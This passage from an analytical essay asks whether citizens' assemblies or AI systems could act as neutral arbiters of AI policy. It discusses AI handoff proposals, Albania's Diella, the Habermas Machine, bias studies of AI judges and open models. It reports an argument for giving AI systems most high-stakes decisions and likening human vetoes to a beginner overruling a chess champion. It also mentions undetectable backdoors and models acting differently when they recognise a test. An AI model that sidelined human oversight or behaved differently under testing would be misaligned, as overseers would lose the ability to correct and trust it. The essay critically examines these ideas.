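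The objection about consent is harder to answer. Nobody voted for the 99 people in Dublin, and the rest of the public could not dismiss them. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that asking the public to follow an assembly's conclusions means asking for blind deference. The members changed their minds because they heard evidence that the rest of the public has not, so other people can't tell whether they would have reached the same view.

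One defense of an assembly chosen by lot is that everyone in the pool had an equal chance of serving, which isn't true of most advisory panels. People also accept verdicts from juries they never elected. But a trial jury applies a law the legislature has already passed, while an assembly on AI might be asked what the law should be. An equal chance of serving also doesn't give those who aren't chosen a say in how the members use their power.

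The better reply is that an assembly need not have the last word. In Ireland, voters decided on the members' recommendations, so people who distrusted the assembly could overrule it. This largely meets the objection but gives lobbyists another chance. An AI company that could not identify the members in time to lobby them would still know what they had proposed, and could spend as much as the law allowed on defeating it in parliament or at a referendum.

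A national vote also gives no say to people in other countries who use the same models. In 2021 a group of organisations tried to represent everyone by choosing a hundred people from around the world by lottery for a Global Assembly on climate change. Its members presented their conclusions at that year's UN climate summit, but no government was obliged to respond.

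## Could an AI system be the neutral arbiter?

A company may be able to influence members of a citizens' assembly through their jobs, their relatives or the newspapers they read. An AI arbiter would draw no salary, face no election and have no use for a seat on a company's board. In the honesty condition, k would therefore be zero, because no part of a $100 million gain could reach the judge as a favour. An AI arbiter could also read far more than a person, finishing ten thousand pages by morning if a company released them the night before a hearing.

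The best argument for an AI arbiter is that people could test its neutrality. An examiner could give a model 1,000 versions of a case, changing only the company's name or the party in power, and count how often the ruling changed. This test would not work on a human arbiter, such as a judge, bishop or professor, who would remember the earlier versions.

Some results are encouraging. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a legal problem that other researchers had already given to US federal judges. The model reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. Some of the judges may have bent a harsh rule on purpose, which isn't always a fault. The experiment also had a legally correct answer to check against, which the data-centre case lacks.

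Even if an AI system has no financial stake in its decisions, its supplier can. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders report in Schneier on Security that the agency running Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, has begun to reward vendors whose AI rejects requests for "wasteful" treatment.

### Whose values would it use?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI risk, wanted to keep programmers from imposing their own morality on everyone else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, you want a diamond and choose box A because you think the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense you wanted box B, and an AI that knew the facts could act on that wish.

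The AI would apply this reasoning to everyone alive and act only where their improved wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted blocking an action to require less agreement than approving one. He also hoped rival groups would have less reason to fight over the AI, since none could write its goals.

Nobody knows how to do the calculation. The proposal also faces Brandt's objection to Firth's ideal observer, that two people could know everything relevant and still disagree. In the data-centre case, wiser citizens might all condemn the company's secret threat but remain divided over the right to sue, and the AI would then leave that question undecided. Designers would also have to decide what counts as an improvement in a person, so some of their own morality would still influence the result. Yudkowsky later described the idea as a distant goal for people who already know how to align a superintelligence,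 and advised against trying it first.

The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed something more modest in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). Their adviser would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's observer, but it would apply the user's own principles. For example, a shopper who cared about animals and low prices might learn that her usual choices contradict her concern for animals, and she could then change either her shopping or her principles.

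An AI adviser that reasons from the values its user enters could help a judge apply her values consistently, but it would not settle disagreements between judges whose values differ. If one judge put welfare first, another rights and a third procedure, the adviser would probably give them three well-argued but different rulings. An executive could also enter profit as his highest value unless the designers had excluded it, and by excluding it the designers would be making a moral judgment about his values.

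### Handing over the decision

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, the research group that also published *AI-Enabled Coups*. The essay appeared as a personal guest post.

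He argues that developers can train AI to be virtuous, whereas evolution was not directed at making people virtuous. He also expects that future systems should understand difficult questions better than people do and decide quickly enough to keep up with fast-changing technology. He wants these systems to revise their values in response to moral argument, because nearly every past society did terrible things that it considered normal, and ours probably does too.

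He would hand over power only to systems that met six conditions:

- Strong evidence shows that they have no hidden motives.
- They are good at moral philosophy and interested in getting it right.
- They remain willing to change their values.
- Their preferences are stable, and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question.
- They have already done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company.

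Bentham's Bulldog thinks today's models fail at least the stable-preferences condition. To measure philosophical skill, he suggests surveying professional philosophers or writing a benchmark. Either could identify a model that argues well, but both share a difficulty with Raz's test. Philosophers disagree about many of the answers, so they couldn't mark the model's conclusions the way they would mark arithmetic.

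Bentham's Bulldog compares giving people a veto over the AI systems to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would only make Carlsen play worse. But it is harder to verify good moral judgment than skill at chess, where anyone can see who won. He also argues that democracies already hand decisions to elected representatives, and that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them. Estlund would reply that being right doesn't give anyone authority over others. Voters can also dismiss their representatives. Ideally, Bentham's Bulldog would make an early handover reversible too, through a legal process for taking power back in case the AI systems tried to lock in their own values.

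*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that AI systems might choose to return decisions to people, and that people should therefore keep their own institutions running in the meantime. Keeping them running would also make the legal right to take power back more useful, since a parliament that had not met for 20 years would struggle to govern.

The most serious objection came from a reader who commented on the essay in Forethought's newsletter. States and powerful companies can control AI models more completely than anyone can control a person, because they can rewrite the models. Whoever controlled an arbiter's model would therefore capture every institution that obeyed it, all at once. If AI systems could vote, their owners could create millions of systems to vote as instructed.

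Bentham's Bulldog answered that a model under a corporation's control presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that if a state did make a model virtuous, the model's decisions should be good. The reader replied that a company could build a virtuous model to win people's trust, then change it after the handover. The reader's argument is stronger, because the six conditions concern the model at the time of the handover, and an owner could retrain it the following week. Pope Leo's warning about a few people determining an AI's morality applies equally to those who can alter it later.

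For some protection, the essay suggests that an international project could build the models, or that governments could require models from several developers to agree on a plan, with outside investigators checking for collusion. The reader doubted this would help, since a conspiracy would need only a few developers.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system named Diella would join his cabinet and oversee public procurement. It would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Procurement is a sensible place to try an AI arbiter because bids are documents, most of the rules are in writing, and human officials may know the bidders. Rama calls Albania a country of cousins, where everybody knows somebody. *Albania,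 el laboratorio de Europa* (El País, 2026) reports that the avatar, in a speech to parliament, claimed to have no relatives to favour and no friends who wanted contracts.

More than a year later, there is no public sign that Diella has decided a single tender. Rama told critics that his government was not delegating final decisions to it. Its actual work is useful but doesn't involve judging anyone. It helps people use e-Albania, the state's website for public services. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) relays totals from the avatar's video message: more than 3 million interactions since January 2025, and help with more than 160,000 official documents.

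The National Agency for the Information Society, a state body known as AKSHI, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and still runs it. Diella has no staff or budget of its own, and the government never named anyone legally responsible for its decisions, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible.

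In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors moved against eight people, including the agency's director and her deputy, as Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported. Both women were placed under house arrest. Prosecutors allege that senior officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

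The authorities have frozen more than €40 million in property and cash. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), the director and deputy director had been charged by August 2026, but none of the accused had been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development, and nothing suggests that anyone used Diella to commit a crime.

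The allegations are therefore not evidence that the software failed, but they do show why having no cousins does little to make Diella neutral. The prime minister appointed Diella and can presumably remove it. A state agency pays for it and controls what it can see, and Diella can't compel anybody to do anything. An official who wanted to favour a bidder could change the documents Diella received without touching the avatar itself.

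The procurement system is still at an early stage. According to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, Rama announced that experts had written 450 pages of specifications and that the World Bank had raised no objection. In November 2026 he said work on the system was beginning and that AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to focus on procurement.

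Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes Rama's promise that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. This is the most promising part of the plan because it would make a dishonest award easier to detect, whether a person or an AI system had made it.

### The Habermas Machine

AI might be more useful in helping people to agree than in deciding for them. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who based legitimate decisions on free discussion among equals. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works in four steps:

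1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might support.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner.
4. Members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one comparison, a person in each group acted as a human mediator and wrote statements too, and participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' opinions tended to move closer together during the process. Successful statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's. The researchers got similar results from a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative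 of the British population.

A preference of 56% to 44% is a real but fairly small advantage, and it measures what participants liked. The system doesn't check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could get a clear and popular statement of it. It also considers only the people taking part. If the developer and the county's school board used it in the data-centre case, they might reach a compromise that both liked but that was worse for the people the model would later injure.

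Later studies make the idea look harder to use at scale. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from 3,000 people and asked another 4,500 to judge summaries of such opinions. The 18 language models it tested persistently underrepresented minority views. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI and expected it to be worse.

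### Measuring AI judges

The tests that make AI attractive as an arbiter have also found many faults. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

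Anthropic got a better result from a different test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and scored how evenly they responded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly below models from Google and xAI, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Claude was also the main grader, but this does not seem to have helped it much, since two competitors' models scored higher. The test measured whether models treat two users alike, which is easier than ruling between them.

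The evidence on culture is less settled. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that the values in OpenAI models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed in *Randomness, Not Representation* that such results can change with how the questions are formatted, so a model may not have a stable cultural outlook.

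Wording affects moral verdicts too. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with people on moral dilemmas. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and most were biased towards answering "no" however the question was phrased. An AI judge with this bias could answer "no" both when a lawyer asked whether to keep the Friday amendment and when her opponent asked whether to cancel it. The researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, a stage its developer controls.

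AI judges can also favour models from their own developer. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared nine AI judges with human experts on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave higher scores than deserved to their own answers and to those of other models from the same developer. Such bias can occur even if nobody has tried to influence the judge or told it which model wrote an answer. An AI arbiter deciding whether its developer's newest model was safe would therefore have something like a conflict of interest, even though it has no interests of its own.

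Developers have replaced most of these models, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current models. Some of the faults also look fixable. A court could ask every question in both forms, hide the names of the parties and bar any model from judging models in its own family.

### Why three AI judges may amount to one

Bentham's Bulldog relies on a panel of models from different developers to prevent a power grab. Such a panel can cancel out these biases only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, models that chose wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors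 even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Developers train models on much of the same text and use similar methods, which may explain part of the resemblance.

Suppose three AI judges each give the right verdict 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If they make mistakes independently, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.8%. A unanimous verdict is therefore right about 98% of the time.

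Now suppose that half of each judge's mistakes come from something all three share, such as the same misleading sources. In 10% of cases they all go wrong together. In the rest, each goes wrong separately one time in nine, which keeps its overall accuracy at 80%. The chance that a unanimous verdict is right is then

0.9 × (8/9)³ ÷ [0.9 × (8/9)³ + 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³] = 0.86, or 86%.

The second panel's unanimous verdicts are wrong about nine times as often as the first's, but an observer would think the second panel more reliable because it is unanimous in 73% of cases and the first in only 52%. A human judge with a different education and sources might therefore improve the panel more than another model would, even if she made more mistakes.

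### Finding facts, advising and ruling

An AI system could do several jobs for an arbiter, and evidence that would justify using it for one job may be far too weak for another.

| Role | What it would do in the data-centre case | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Compare the amendment with the drafting record and mark every change that nobody requested | Low error rates on records where investigators already know the answer, including some with forged documents |
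| Mediating | Draft a text that the developer and the campaign group might both accept | People on the losing side recognise their own views in the draft |
| Advising | Set out the best case for each ruling | Answers that survive rewording, and trials in which judges who use it still catch its mistakes |
| Ruling | Uphold or cancel the amendment | All of the above, agreement on whose values it applies, and a secure way to correct or remove it |

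Fact-finding is the easiest role to justify for an AI system because people can check the results, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat rechecked pollution readings. The committee aide missed the clause about safety testers, which a model from a different developer would probably have found in seconds. Researchers have found that some models behave differently when they seem to recognise a test, so the checks should include real cases chosen afterwards.

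Judges already take advice from AI. Schneier and Sanders mention a Colombian judge who used it to help decide a case in 2023, and an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, who later consulted it on the ordinary meaning of words in a statute. Judges may have no duty to disclose this. Schneier and Sanders are open to individual judges choosing their own tools, but they worry that one large company's product could dominate the courts. Every court would then share the same mistakes, and appeals courts might repeat them instead of correcting them.

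An AI's advice can also become a ruling without anyone intending it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes trusting AI systems that could betray us from letting them make decisions on their own. A reader responded that a president might make every decision himself but base them all on an AI's briefings, which looks like handing over the decisions "in disguise". One test would be to record each judge's view before she sees the AI's advice, then count how often her decision departs from that advice. If she almost always follows the advice, even when it contradicts her initial view, the AI is effectively making the rulings.

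Better models will not be enough to show that an AI system can rule neutrally. Even an accurate, stable model free of favouritism would have to choose whether to put welfare, rights or fair procedure first. A legislature could tell it which to put first, but the model would then be enforcing the legislature's morality and could hardly judge the legislature independently.

### Would an open model solve the problem?

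Supporters of open AI models have a good reply to the objection about capture. If anyone can download the arbiter's model, thousands of outsiders can test it for bias. They can also compute a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that the version in use is the one the public has examined, so a company could not change the arbiter without anyone noticing.

Openness doesn't remove the maker's influence, though. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download in January 2025, and users soon found that it avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated official positions on them. Perplexity, an American company, retrained it to answer these questions and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity could do this only because the model was open, but it replaced DeepSeek's choices with its own, and a court would still have to choose between the two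 versions.

Inspection may also miss deliberate tampering. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, for at least some simple kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can hide a trigger that no efficient test will find, even with the whole model open to inspection. Publishing the training data and methods would help, because others could then repeat the training. Switzerland's public universities published both for their model Apertus in September 2025. Repeating the training of a frontier model would cost far more, and few groups besides the developer's competitors could afford it.

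Public control would reduce the company's influence over the arbiter but increase the government's. This may be acceptable if the arbiter judges only companies, but advocates of a higher authority want to restrain governments too, and Diella already belongs to a public agency. A better arrangement would divide control, so that one body chose the model, another supplied the evidence, and neither could approve an update alone. Each body would need members, money and a way to remove dishonest members, so the AI arbiter would depend on the kind of human overseers it was supposed to replace.

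Another weakness of an open AI judge is that lawyers could test their arguments on it in advance, which they can't do with a human judge. Since its rulings can depend on wording, a company's lawyers could download the model, try ten thousand versions of their argument in private and submit the one that won most often. A campaign group with a smaller computing budget could try fewer. Keeping the model secret would make this testing much harder, but it would also prevent the public from checking the judge.
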